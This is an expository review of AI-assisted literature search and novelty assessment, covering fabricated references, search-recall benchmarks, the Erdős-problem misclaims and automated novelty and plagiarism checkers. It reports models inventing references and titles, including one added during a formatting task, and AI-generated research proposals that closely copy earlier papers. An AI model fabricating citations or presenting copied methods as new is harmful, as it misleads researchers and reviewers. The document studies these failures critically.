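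ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* for the 2026 conference does not mention fabricated references. It bans "knowingly inaccurate statements", but an author who never checked a reference may not know that it is false. Authors who discover a significant error before publication must tell the programme chairs and then correct or retract the paper. If an author breaks the rules, ICML can reject one paper or all of that author's submissions.

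ICML also lets authors revise accepted papers after the conference, before the final proceedings appear. According to the ICML instructions, the original submission also becomes public, so anyone can see what changed. These rules may differ for the next conference, whose policies Huang, Mairal and colleagues have since announced in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*.

Preprints get much less scrutiny, since arXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists.

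NeurIPS's confidentiality rules forbid reviewers to share anything about a submission with a language model that the conference has not approved, so a reviewer should not paste a reference list into an ordinary chatbot. ACL said it used its software on the final versions of accepted papers partly because they were no longer anonymous. But ICLR's organisers checked references before making decisions, so confidentiality does not prevent a conference from running an early check itself.

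### Rejection or correction

Supporters of rejection argue that a fabricated reference is made-up evidence. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* compares it to an invented experimental result, and argues that neither the number of such references nor the quality of the rest of the paper should matter. If conferences excuse honest mistakes, authors have less reason to check what a model gives them. The post places less importance on whether NeurIPS retracted or corrected the affected 2025 papers than on a clear warning for the future. Fortune notes that under long-standing academic norms, even one fabricated citation would in principle be grounds for rejection.

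The post also describes how a friend of the writer made such a mistake. Shortly before a deadline, the friend gave a model a list of complete, correct references and asked it to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper that listed the friend as an author alongside well-known researchers, and the friend submitted the list without noticing. Nothing in the story suggests that the research was wrong, but the writer argues that authors who use models this way should leave time to check the results.

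Sakai and colleagues argue for correction, partly because authors can copy errors from trusted databases. For example, Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar both omit the first author, Ray, from their records of *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 OpenAI paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei. An incorrect arXiv number for the paper has spread to hundreds of citations. Reference managers can import records like these automatically.

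This is a good argument against accusing authors of AI misuse, but it doesn't show that they read what they cited. Sakai and colleagues concede that authors who copy a false record have not consulted the original source. Anyone who tried to open the "Distraction-based attack prompts" paper would have found nothing to open. ACL's rule also applies whether or not AI was involved in the error.

The better argument for correction is that a proof or experiment can be sound even if the related-work section contains a fabricated reference. Sakai and colleagues say the affected papers earned acceptance through their substantive contributions, but did not assess the papers' quality. The high rate of fabricated references in manuscripts that arXiv rejected suggests such references often accompany other faults, but this pattern is a poor guide to the quality of any one paper.

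Both sides also need to agree on which errors they are punishing. The faulty reference to MuSR, for example, counts as hallucinated under Sakai and colleagues' test but not under the blog post's, because a reader could easily find the paper from its title. ACL's statement is about citations to "non-existent literature", and MuSR exists. ICLR also included references with "egregiously incorrect" details, so its decision would depend on how serious the chairs thought the errors were.

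Checking references at submission could address some of the concerns on each side. Ansari proposes making automated checks mandatory then, and Sakai and colleagues want to add them to the tool that ACL authors already use to check formatting. If authors had a few days to respond, they could clear up a false alarm in a few minutes and fix an innocent mistake before a reviewer saw it. An author who ignored the warning and left in a fabricated reference would have a much weaker excuse. Sakai and colleagues also want a record of whether authors made the corrections they promised, because it is often unclear whether those corrections reach the final version.

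Spinellis doubts that better checking would solve the underlying problem. A colleague described hallucinated references as "very much typos" that do not change a paper's conclusions, which Spinellis takes as a sign that many citations serve no purpose. A long reference list once showed that an author knew the literature, but authors can now generate one with a model with almost no effort. He proposes that conferences ask for fewer references, each tied to a claim, and replace most related-work sections with a stored record of an AI-assisted search, including the queries and the papers found.

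Such a record would let reviewers see where the authors had looked and repeat the search, but it would omit any important paper the search missed. Shorter reference lists would leave fewer references to check, but some researchers could lose credit for earlier work.

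## Earlier work that AI search fails to find

An omission is harder to detect than a fabricated reference, which a reader can expose by looking up its title. To find an omission, the reader has to search for a paper without knowing whether it exists. A related-work section that leaves out Castellano and Wu may still look thorough if it cites forty real papers and describes each one accurately. Retrieval can make omissions harder to notice, because it removes most of the fabricated references that might have made a reader suspicious.

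### Recall and the paper that matters

Suppose 40 papers bear on whether a monitoring model can catch coding agents that cheat. A search returns 50 papers, and 32 of them are among the 40. Its precision is 32/50, or 64%, and its recall is 32/40, or 80%.

For background reading, 80% recall is enough, but a single missing paper can refute a novelty claim. If the search missed papers at random, it would have a 20% chance of missing Castellano and Wu. But searches find some kinds of paper much more easily than others. Suppose 35 of the 40 are established papers, which the search finds 90% of the time, and the other 5, including Castellano and Wu, are recent preprints, which it finds 10% of the time. On average it still finds 32 papers (31.5 + 0.5), or 80%, but the chance of missing Castellano and Wu is now 90%.

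Researchers can estimate the precision of their own search by reading the results, but they can't calculate its recall because they don't know how many relevant papers exist. Benchmarks avoid this problem by fixing a set of correct answers in advance, so their scores depend heavily on how that set was built.

### Recall on computer science papers

*ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 1,111 search requests on topics across computer science. To build the set of correct papers for each request, its software reworded the request in ten ways and ran every version through Google, arXiv and Semantic Scholar. It then collected the papers that the best results cited and the papers that cited them. Language models read the titles and abstracts and kept the papers that fully matched the request. When three experts re-scored a sample, they agreed with the models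 on 129 of the 150 accepted papers (86%) and thought 13 of 300 rejected papers should have been accepted.

The best complete search system, PaperScout, found 35.2% of the correct papers. It searches repeatedly and automatically selects which citations to follow. Google Scholar found 9.6%, although a person using it would normally rephrase a failed search.

Pan and colleagues also had researchers revise 100 of the requests and their correct sets by hand, and gave several models the same search tools. GPT-5.6-Sol found 64.8% of the papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 41.5%. GPT-5.6-Sol made about twice as many tool calls as Gemini, and its queries averaged three words instead of five. Each of its searches turned up 17 new candidates, compared with 7 for Gemini. People searching by hand could also try many short, varied queries instead of one long one.

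GPT-5.6-Sol found 81.7% of the papers when a request named a dataset or experimental setting, but only 40.5% when the request set boundaries, such as excluding a neighbouring topic. Many novelty checks are closer to the second type. For example, a search for Castellano and Wu has to separate monitoring experiments in which the agents know about the monitor from the many in which they don't.

Errors in the correct sets can make these scores too low or too high. If 14% of the accepted papers don't match, a search that returned every true match and nothing else would score only about 86%. But the sets included only papers that some search had already found, so a paper that every search misses doesn't lower any score. The second problem is more serious for novelty checks, which depend on papers that are hard to find.

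Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, relied on human choices instead. They took 250 computer science preprints from June 2025 and treated the arXiv papers that each one cited, about 37 on average, as the correct set. Keyword searches of scholarly databases never found more than about 15% of them, even among 100,000 candidates. When the software also followed the reference lists of the papers it had retrieved, recall rose above 80%, but only for someone willing to look through 10,000 candidates:

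| Candidates examined | Cited papers found | Candidates that were cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.6% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 51.9% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | Over 80% | About 0.3% |

The first three rows show results for the best ranking method that Sahu and colleagues tried. Even with that method, a researcher would have to look through 1,000 papers to find about half of those cited in a preprint. The software also had the full text of each preprint, while a researcher starting a project has only an idea.

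Reference lists are an imperfect standard too, because authors cite software, standard methods and their own colleagues as well as work on the same topic. An LLM judge rated 51.4% of the authors' references as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% of the papers in equally long lists from the two best rankings. Authors were also about 2.5 times as likely to cite themselves or a co-author. Scoring against reference lists therefore penalizes a search system for leaving out Adam, a standard training algorithm, and gives it no credit for finding an important paper that the authors missed.

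This comparison probably overstates the software's performance, because the judge and the ranking methods both used only the title and abstract of each candidate. Nobody checked the judge against human ratings. The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which rejected almost half of the good citations in Leung and colleagues' test of citation checkers.

*TaxoBench* (2026) compares the papers that deep research agents find with those that experts cite in surveys. The best of seven agents, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the expert-cited papers. Three newer agents reached at most 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) counts a paper as correct if authors said it inspired their research. This excludes routine citations, but it still leaves out any paper the authors didn't know about.

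None of these benchmarks tests GPT-6 or other models of its generation, which may find more.

### Why searches miss papers

The most familiar cause is that earlier work uses different vocabulary from the search. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* that automated novelty checkers also have this weakness when they search for keywords taken from an idea. Embeddings help, but the matching paper still has to rank highly. According to *ScholarCatalyst*, a search agent receives only the retriever's top candidates at each step. If the agent receives 20 papers and Castellano and Wu's paper ranks 60th, the agent cannot assess its relevance. Some newer systems remove this limit by letting the agent search the raw text of the whole collection with ordinary file tools.

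A second cause is that many indexes hold only titles and abstracts. If Castellano and Wu had told the agents about the monitor in just one of their experiments and not mentioned this in the abstract, a search for that experiment would have nothing to match in such an index. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has the same weakness, because their judges never read the full papers. OpenScholar avoids this by splitting whole papers into passages.

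New preprints also take time to reach an index. Rao and Callison-Burch blamed this delay for GPT-5's poor references to papers from 2026. Researchers can partly avoid the delay by browsing arXiv's newest listings.

Searches also favour much-cited work. When Pan and colleagues asked for papers that tested a particular method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images, the agents drifted toward popular papers about the benchmark itself. Following citations can make this worse. Reference lists lead only to older papers, most often widely cited ones, and a preprint posted last month appears in almost none of them. Looking up the papers that cite an older one can turn up a new preprint, but only once the index has processed the preprint's references.

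Finally, a search can find papers on the right topic that don't meet the request's other conditions. Pan and colleagues describe a request for work on remote replication (copying data to a distant site) that excluded local replication. The agents treated the excluded term as something to look for, and none of the three search systems found any of the eight correct papers. On another request, for evidence that autonomous robots outperform robots steered by people, the systems found related papers but none of the nine that made the comparison. Further searching may not help, because the agent keeps exploring the wrong group of papers.

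### Asking the same question again

Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, tested whether an agent returns the same sources twice. In April 2026, they sent Google's deep research agent an identical cybersecurity question ten times and compared the web addresses cited in each pair of reports:

overlap = addresses cited in both reports / addresses cited in either report

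On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical lists), the median score across the 45 pairs was just over 0.01. The reports typically cited 79 addresses each, so a typical pair would share only one or two.

The reports were more similar in what they discussed. The median overlap in the names they mentioned, such as organisations, products and techniques, was 0.12. Overlap was highest for countries and hacking groups, which come from short, well-known lists. In most categories, new names still appeared at a steady rate in the tenth report.

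The sources may still have been good despite the low overlap, because the question was broad and many pages could have supported an answer. If each run had drawn at random from a pool of equally suitable pages, an overlap this small would imply a pool of about 4,000 pages. A narrow question about one research idea has far fewer relevant papers, so repeated runs might agree more. Pykälä and Kaski tested only one system and one prompt, and counted the same source at two addresses as two sources. They also couldn't tell how much of the variation came from the search and how much from the writing.

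One run that finds no earlier work is weak evidence that none exists. If each run had a 30% chance of finding Castellano and Wu's preprint, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of five independent runs found it (1 − 0.7^5). When looking for earlier work, researchers should keep everything that any run returns, instead of using Naser's filter to keep only the references that recur. Repeating the search won't help if the paper is missing from the index, so some runs should use different databases and search terms.

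### AI safety work outside the databases

Much research on AI safety never becomes a conference paper. Researchers post results on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and AI companies publish reports on their own websites. Some safety tests appear only in a system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks.

Scholarly databases and benchmarks both cover forum and blog posts poorly. Pan and colleagues' collection contains only arXiv papers, and Sahu and colleagues ignored references to anything outside arXiv, so a search system could miss every relevant forum post without losing points on either benchmark. OpenScholar's index is also limited to papers, so it leaves out blog posts, which in AI safety could be the earlier work. AI safety researchers therefore need to search the open web as well as scholarly databases.

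The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third annual survey of the field by Arb Research, shows how much effort a broad search takes. It contains about 800 links. The team gathered every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, as well as all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added every Alignment Forum post, LessWrong's posts on AI, conference pages and a year of Twitter. They included "steerability" because some academics use it instead of "alignment". The word "alignment" also brought in unrelated papers on indexing sequences.

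The team behind one review used a language model to help filter more than 3,000 links, but this left systematic gaps, and the team went through the filtered links by hand. The review's *Methodology* web page warns that "AI scrapes miss lots of things" and that a paper's absence is not strong evidence about its relevance.

The review also contained invented titles. One section covered AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment. A reader who appears to be from the company commented that the section's three listed outputs had titles that did not exist, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment", although the links led to real work. The section also listed a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which the reader could not find. Its web address included "example-critique", which suggests a placeholder. The comment supplied the titles of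 three real papers, including "Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap", and the section now lists those papers and no critique.

When another reader asked how much AI assistance had gone into the review, the authors replied that it was "written entirely by us" and pointed to their description of how they had used language models. They had used models to help collect pages, extract details such as titles, sort links and format the final text. They said they gave the models one simple task at a time and closely reviewed the results. This account is consistent with the earlier reader's complaint, because a model could have invented a title while extracting or formatting an entry that a person had chosen. This is a guess, but it would explain why the links were correct.

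Ten friends had reviewed a draft, and the authors had asked fifty safety researchers to check the parts they knew best. Either these reviewers overlooked the invented titles or the errors appeared during final formatting. A reader who knew the real papers noticed them. Four bad entries out of about 800 is an error rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could be higher because the reader had checked only one section. The errors also hid real work, since anyone searching that section for "Self-Other Overlap" would have found nothing.

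### The Erdős problems

A successful search can also lead to a false novelty claim. Paul Erdős posed thousands of mathematical problems in papers and letters, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that records which ones are solved. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

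Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published papers, unknown to him, that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

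The misunderstanding arose because "found" can mean either "located" or "worked out", and because "open" on Bloom's website meant only that he knew of no solution. Researchers make the same mistake when they search a database, find nothing and write that nobody has tried their idea.

Olson (2025), in the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, writes that GPT-5 took answers from the internet and passed them off as its own. According to Bloom's reply, GPT-5 had found ten solutions missing from a specialist's catalogue, and people, not GPT-5, announced them as new.

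Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes a similar mistake two months later. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first solution to an Erdős problem by a language model working alone. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that he had fallen for this twice and asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully.

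In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported using Gemini to go through 700 conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others, so more than two-thirds of the problems it settled had already been solved.

AI systems have since solved many problems that were still open. Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve another Erdős problem in January, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, one of his best-known problems, and a DeepMind agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. OpenAI announced solutions to three more in August. An announcement that AI has solved an open problem is now quite likely to be true, but checking it still requires a literature search.

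Earlier work is easier to search for in mathematics than in AI research. Each Erdős problem has a number and a fixed statement, and users of the Erdős problems website check new claims within hours. An idea for a safety experiment has no agreed wording, so researchers may disagree about whether a paper covers it. When Shahid and colleagues had experts judge the novelty of 51 research ideas, the experts sometimes relied on their own knowledge of the field, because the most relevant papers the software found were often not enough to decide.

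## Judging whether an idea is new

After a search returns a list of papers, someone has to decide whether any of them already contains the idea. Research systems that run without supervision have to automate this decision, because they generate more ideas than they have the resources to test.

### The keyword loop in The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, which produces whole research papers, comes from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, explain how it checks an idea before testing it:

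1. A language model receives the idea and an instruction to "be a harsh critic for novelty".
2. The model writes a search query. The prompt advises that a query works best if the model can recall the exact title or authors of the paper it is looking for.
3. Semantic Scholar returns its top ten results with their abstracts.
4. The model either writes another query or announces a decision. It has up to ten rounds.

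The advice in step 2 doesn't help with papers newer than the model's training text. The prompt also tells the model to call an idea novel if it has searched sufficiently and found no paper that significantly overlaps. If the search misses such a paper, the model will therefore call the idea novel.

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the AI Scientist with GPT-4o on energy-efficient recommender systems. It generated ten ideas and labelled several as novel that were already established. One was micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model on very small portions of the data at a time. Beel and colleagues blame the system's simple keyword searches. Searching abstracts is also likely to miss such familiar techniques, because abstracts seldom mention them. The test covered only one topic and used a model from 2024.

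The software finds the verdict by searching the model's reply for "decision made: novel" or "decision made: not novel". When Shahid and colleagues tested the prompt on 32 ideas, the model reached no decision on 18, so a default setting determined more than half of the verdicts. Their paper says in one place that undecided ideas count as novel and in another that they don't.

A newer version of The AI Scientist searches the literature while it develops an idea, but it does not produce a separate judgment of novelty. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop, with the organisers' consent. One scored high enough to be accepted, though the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team withdrew it as planned. This was the first time a fully AI-generated paper had passed workshop peer review. Passing does not establish that the paper's idea was new, because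 reviewers notice overlap only with papers they know or look up.

### Filtering, reranking and comparing

Shahid and colleagues built the Idea Novelty Checker to find closer matches than a keyword loop does. It works in four steps:

1. **Collect.** A language model writes keyword queries and possible titles for Semantic Scholar. A second search compares the whole idea with passages of about 500 words from papers. If the idea grew out of particular papers, the system also adds papers similar to those.
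2. **Filter.** The system turns the idea and each paper into embeddings and keeps the 100 closest papers.
3. **Rerank.** GPT-4o orders these papers by how well they match the idea's purpose, mechanism (its technical approach), evaluation and area of application. The top ten go forward.
4. **Compare and decide.** GPT-4o reads the idea, the ten titles and abstracts, and 15 examples that experts have labelled. It answers "novel" or "not novel" and gives reasons.

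The checker counts an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation. A new combination of these, or a new area of application, is also enough. This definition is generous. In the invented example, a plan to test coding agents that know about their monitor would pass even if Castellano and Wu had already run the same test on chat assistants.

The final step agreed with the experts on 81% of the 32 test ideas. Calling every idea novel would have scored 59%, because the experts labelled 19 of them novel. The prompt from The AI Scientist scored 47%. The prompt from AI Researcher, an idea generator that Si, Yang and Hashimoto presented in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), scored 78%.

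Shahid and colleagues report that their novelty checker agreed with expert labels about 13% more than AI Researcher did, on a measure that corrects for chance (0.59 against 0.52). That difference is one idea, with 26 judged correctly instead of 25. The experts who labelled the examples in the prompt also labelled the test ideas, which gave the checker an advantage. All the prompts received the same ten papers, so the comparison doesn't test literature search.

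A separate experiment did. Shahid and colleagues took 58 ideas that were not novel, 45 of them from published papers, and removed parts of the system:

| Version | Ideas correctly called "not novel" |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52 of 58 (90%) |
| Reranking by general relevance, not by facet | 8 of 58 (14%) |
| Embedding filter without reranking | 6 of 58 (10%) |
| Passage search only | 5 of 58 (9%) |
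| Keyword search only | 3 of 58 (5%) |

The version that reranked by general relevance still found about eight of the full system's ten papers, so the verdict must often have depended on the other two. The full system caught more old ideas, but the experiment included no novel ones, so a program that always answered "not novel" would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many new ideas the full system rejects by mistake.

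The wording of the prompt also matters. Two automatically generated prompts both asked whether an idea used a unique method and how it compared with existing work. One got six of ten sample ideas right, and the other got none.

### Checking one claim at a time

Most good papers contain some old ideas as well as new ones, so a check that rejects a whole proposal for one overlap will discard useful work. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, built ClaimNov, which splits a proposal into between one and four claims about its problem, method, resources or results. It finds the most similar claims in a set of earlier papers and has a model rate how fully each one covers the new claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (completely). It rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and sorts them from highest to lowest, giving e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. Then it combines them:

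coverage = (e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.25e₃ + …) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …)

The claim's novelty score is 1 minus its coverage. Suppose one earlier paper covers a claim completely (e₁ = 1) and the other nine are unrelated (0). The coverage is 1/1.998, so the novelty score is about 0.5, even though that one paper shows the claim is not new. The score alone would be a poor guide, but ClaimNov leaves the final decision to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which receives the full list of claims and matching papers.

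To test ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues reworded each of 95 ICML 2026 papers as four proposals that looked new. The lightest version changed only the voice, while the heaviest started from a different theory and made the numbers vaguer. They hid each original paper among up to 19 related ones. ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 copies (97%) and named the right source for all but one of those. It rejected 1.5% of 400 generated ideas that did not appear in the earlier papers and that researchers later developed at least in part. Without the list of claims, the same judge rejected 11.8% of them.

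Existing novelty checks faced a harder trade-off. Liu and colleagues tested seven, including those from The AI Scientist and AI Researcher. The checks that caught the most old work also rejected the most ideas that researchers went on to pursue.

These results show that a current model can recognise a disguised copy when the original is one of about 20 papers it is given, but not that a search would find the original among millions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the disguised copies and generated the 400 ideas, which may have made them easier for it to judge.

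### Agreement with peer reviewers

A finished paper gives a program more information than an idea does. *Beyond “Not Novel Enough”* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a peer-review pipeline that gathers the works a submission cites, adds the results of five keyword queries and keeps the 20 closest papers. GPT-4.1 extracts the methods, results and novelty claims from each one, compares them with the submission and writes a paragraph on what is new.

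On 182 submissions to ICLR 2025, the pipeline reached the same conclusion about novelty as a human reviewer 75.3% of the time, and its reasoning matched the reviewer's 86.5% of the time. Two human reviewers of the same paper reached the same conclusion 62.8% of the time, and their reasoning matched 65.1% of the time.

The pipeline did not necessarily judge novelty better than people. Afzal and colleagues designed its prompts by studying reviews of the same 182 papers. GPT-4.1 wrote the assessments, rewrote the human reviews in a uniform style and scored how well the two matched. A long assessment that covers methods, applications and earlier work is also more likely to include a point that a given reviewer made. When three PhD students compared the pipeline's assessments with human ones, they preferred the pipeline's in 36% of pairs and called 41% a tie.

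The pipeline was also more lenient than human reviewers. In 16.3% of cases, its assessment was positive and the reviewer's was not, compared with 6.7% between human reviewers. The opposite occurred in 3.0% of cases, compared with 15.0% between human reviewers.

Much of the pipeline's success in finding papers came from the authors' own reference lists. Keyword search alone found only about a third of the full pipeline's ten highest-ranked papers, so a researcher who has an idea but no reference list can't expect the same results.

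*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) sets a harder task with the benchmark RINoBench. A model reads a research idea and about 25 related papers, then scores the idea from 1 (everything in it already exists) to 5 (highly innovative) and gives reasons. The 1,381 ideas come from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, and the correct scores are averages of the reviewers' ratings.

Schopf and Färber measured accuracy with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the five scores and averages the results, so rare scores count as much as common ones. A perfect model would get 100. GPT-5 did best of seven models, with 17.2. Choosing scores at random would get about 18.5, given how often each score occurs in the test set.

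GPT-5's scores were off by 0.93 points on average. Answering 3 every time would give a smaller average error of 0.86, though Schopf and Färber call errors the size of GPT-5's relatively low. The models mostly chose 3 or 4, and none of them correctly identified any of the 15 ideas with the lowest score.

The models' explanations were much better than their scores. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the points reviewers made about what was already known. This gap may exist because the ICLR ratings combined "novelty and significance", so a model could correctly identify the overlap with earlier work and still score the significance of the rest differently from reviewers.

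ClaimNov's 97% is compatible with these near-random scores because recognising a copy is easier than judging how significant a difference is. RINoBench also leaves out the cases that matter most for a novelty check, those in which a reviewer objected because of a paper the authors had missed. Schopf and Färber excluded them by discarding ideas if they couldn't trace the reviewers' arguments to the idea or to the papers it cited.

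### What experts found

Si, Yang and Hashimoto also ran the best-known comparison of AI and human ideas. Language-technology researchers who didn't know which proposals came from a model rated the AI ones more novel on average.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about it. Other researchers then reviewed the papers without knowing whether the ideas came from people or AI. Scores, including those for novelty, fell more for AI ideas than for human ones, and the AI ideas no longer scored higher. This suggests that an idea can seem more original as a proposal than it does after someone has carried it out.

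Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked a different question. They told 13 experts to presume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The 50 documents included 36 new proposals, which they had generated with AI Researcher's code and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rest were published examples, four from Si and colleagues and ten from The AI Scientist. The final scores were:

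| Score | Meaning | Documents | Confirmed by a source author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step by step | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | A large part of the method comes from two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | The method partly overlaps with existing ones | 16 | Not required |
| 2 | The method slightly resembles existing ones | 14 | Not required |
| 1 | The method is completely original | 2 | Not required |

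Gupta and Pruthi count scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. Source authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 documents (24%). Another six (12%) were unconfirmed because the source authors could not be reached, and 16 (32%) overlapped in part.

To confirm a case, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier papers' authors about each document that an expert had initially scored 4 or 5, and changed the score if those authors disagreed. Their counts imply that they got answers about 18 documents and lowered six of them to 2 or 3. If authors had rejected the same share of the six unconfirmed cases, the total would be 16 confirmed cases, or 32%. Authors are not neutral judges, because they may welcome the chance to claim credit, but they did reject a third of the accusations.

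One example from Si and colleagues shows how the instruction changes the result. The proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", describes a way to estimate how unsure a language model is. Each step corresponds to a step in a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun, but with new terms, such as "resonance graph" for what the paper calls a weighted adjacency matrix. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the original reviewers missed the match because they were rating novelty and feasibility, not looking for copying. New terms can make a familiar method seem original to someone rating its novelty, but they are less likely to mislead someone looking for an earlier paper that matches each step.

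Experts who expect plagiarism may also see it too readily. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge this risk, and the overturned cases suggest it was real. The experts could choose three of the five proposals on their topic, and may have picked those that looked familiar. But they had limited time and probably missed some sources.

"Plagiarism" may be the wrong word, since a close match does not show that the model copied a particular paper. The model may have arrived at the same method by combining common techniques. The distinction doesn't matter for a novelty claim, because the method already existed.

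### How automated detectors performed

AI Researcher has a built-in novelty check that searches Semantic Scholar and asks a model whether any of the ten closest papers is substantially the same as the proposal. The check discards only about 1% of proposals. All the documents that scored 5 in Gupta and Pruthi's study had passed a check of this kind.

To find out why, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write 480 deliberate copies of published papers, paraphrased to avoid detection. They then measured how many copies two models caught:

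| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper itself | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Its memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models usually recognised a copy when they had the source, so most of the failures came from the search. If they judged the papers they found as well as the ones they were given, the search found the source about 58% of the time for Claude (51.3 ÷ 88.8) and 77% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have scored better from memory because it had written the copies.

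OpenScholar and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, each received 36 of the copies and caught none. In the real cases, OpenScholar suggested the correct source for only one of the documents with a confirmed score of 4 or 5, and Turnitin for none. Neither tool was designed for the task, and Turnitin matches text, so rewording easily defeats it.

Deliberate copies of a single paper should be easier to catch than proposals that mix several sources, so even the better results may overstate how well these methods detect copying. The experiment also contained no original proposals, so it doesn't show how often these methods would wrongly flag one as copied. Newer models search better than the ones tested here, but as the previous section explained, they still miss many relevant papers.

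### When LLM judges and experts disagree

Some systems have a model rate how original an idea seems. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested such ratings on research questions. They gave models the papers that had inspired a published study and asked for five questions that the papers left open. Two experts and two LLM judges then compared GPT-5.5's best question with the one the study had pursued, and chose the less obvious of the two. The results for 50 pairs were:

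| Assessor | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the published study's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts said many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. The LLM judges could detect this when asked. In a separate test on the same 50 pairs, they rated the published study's question as less tied to a single source in 82% and 90% of cases. But they didn't treat narrowness as a sign that a question was obvious.

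Sinhahajari and colleagues then changed the prompt so that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote broader questions. The average originality score from the Gemini judge fell from 2.39 to 1.90 out of 3. Developers who train or select models using such scores could therefore end up with narrower questions.

Measuring an idea's distance from earlier papers would not solve the problem. The embeddings of the models' questions were farther from the background papers than those of the published studies' questions. A program that equated distance with novelty would therefore have favoured the models' questions, contrary to the experts' judgement.

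The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-5.5. The published studies were among the most cited in their subfields, so their questions were unusually successful. This may be why the experts preferred human questions here, while the reviewers in the 2024 study preferred AI ideas to ones that people had written for that study. In addition, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reconstructed the "human" questions from the published studies. The two experts agreed with each other only 60% of the time, but more often than either agreed with an LLM judge (22–40%).

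None of these assessors checked whether anyone had asked the questions before. Originality ratings can't replace a literature search, because a surprising question may already have been answered and an obvious one may still be open.

### From "nothing similar found" to "new"

Liu and colleagues repeated their test of disguised papers after removing the originals from the set. The correct verdict for each copy was now "novel", although it described a published paper. This tests the comparison step fairly, but it also shows that "novel" means only that an idea differs from the papers the program has seen.

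How much a pass should reassure a researcher depends on how many old ideas the check catches. Suppose that other people have already published 30 out of 100 ideas, and that a check never rejects a new one:

- If it catches half of the old ideas, which is about what Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed with search, 15 old ideas and 70 new ones pass. About 18% of the ideas that pass are old.
- If it catches 97%, as ClaimNov did with the source in its set, about one old idea passes, or just over 1%.
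- If it discards only one idea in 100, as AI Researcher's check does, at least 29 of the 99 that pass are old, or 29%.

A pass can therefore be very weak evidence that an idea is new, especially if the closest work would be a recent preprint.

Researchers can use Liu and colleagues' method to test their own novelty check. They can pick a few recent papers close to their topic, describe each one in different words, and see whether the check finds the originals. If it misses most of them, its failure to find anything similar to a new idea is weak evidence that the idea is new. The test papers should include preprints and forum posts if earlier work on the idea could have appeared there.

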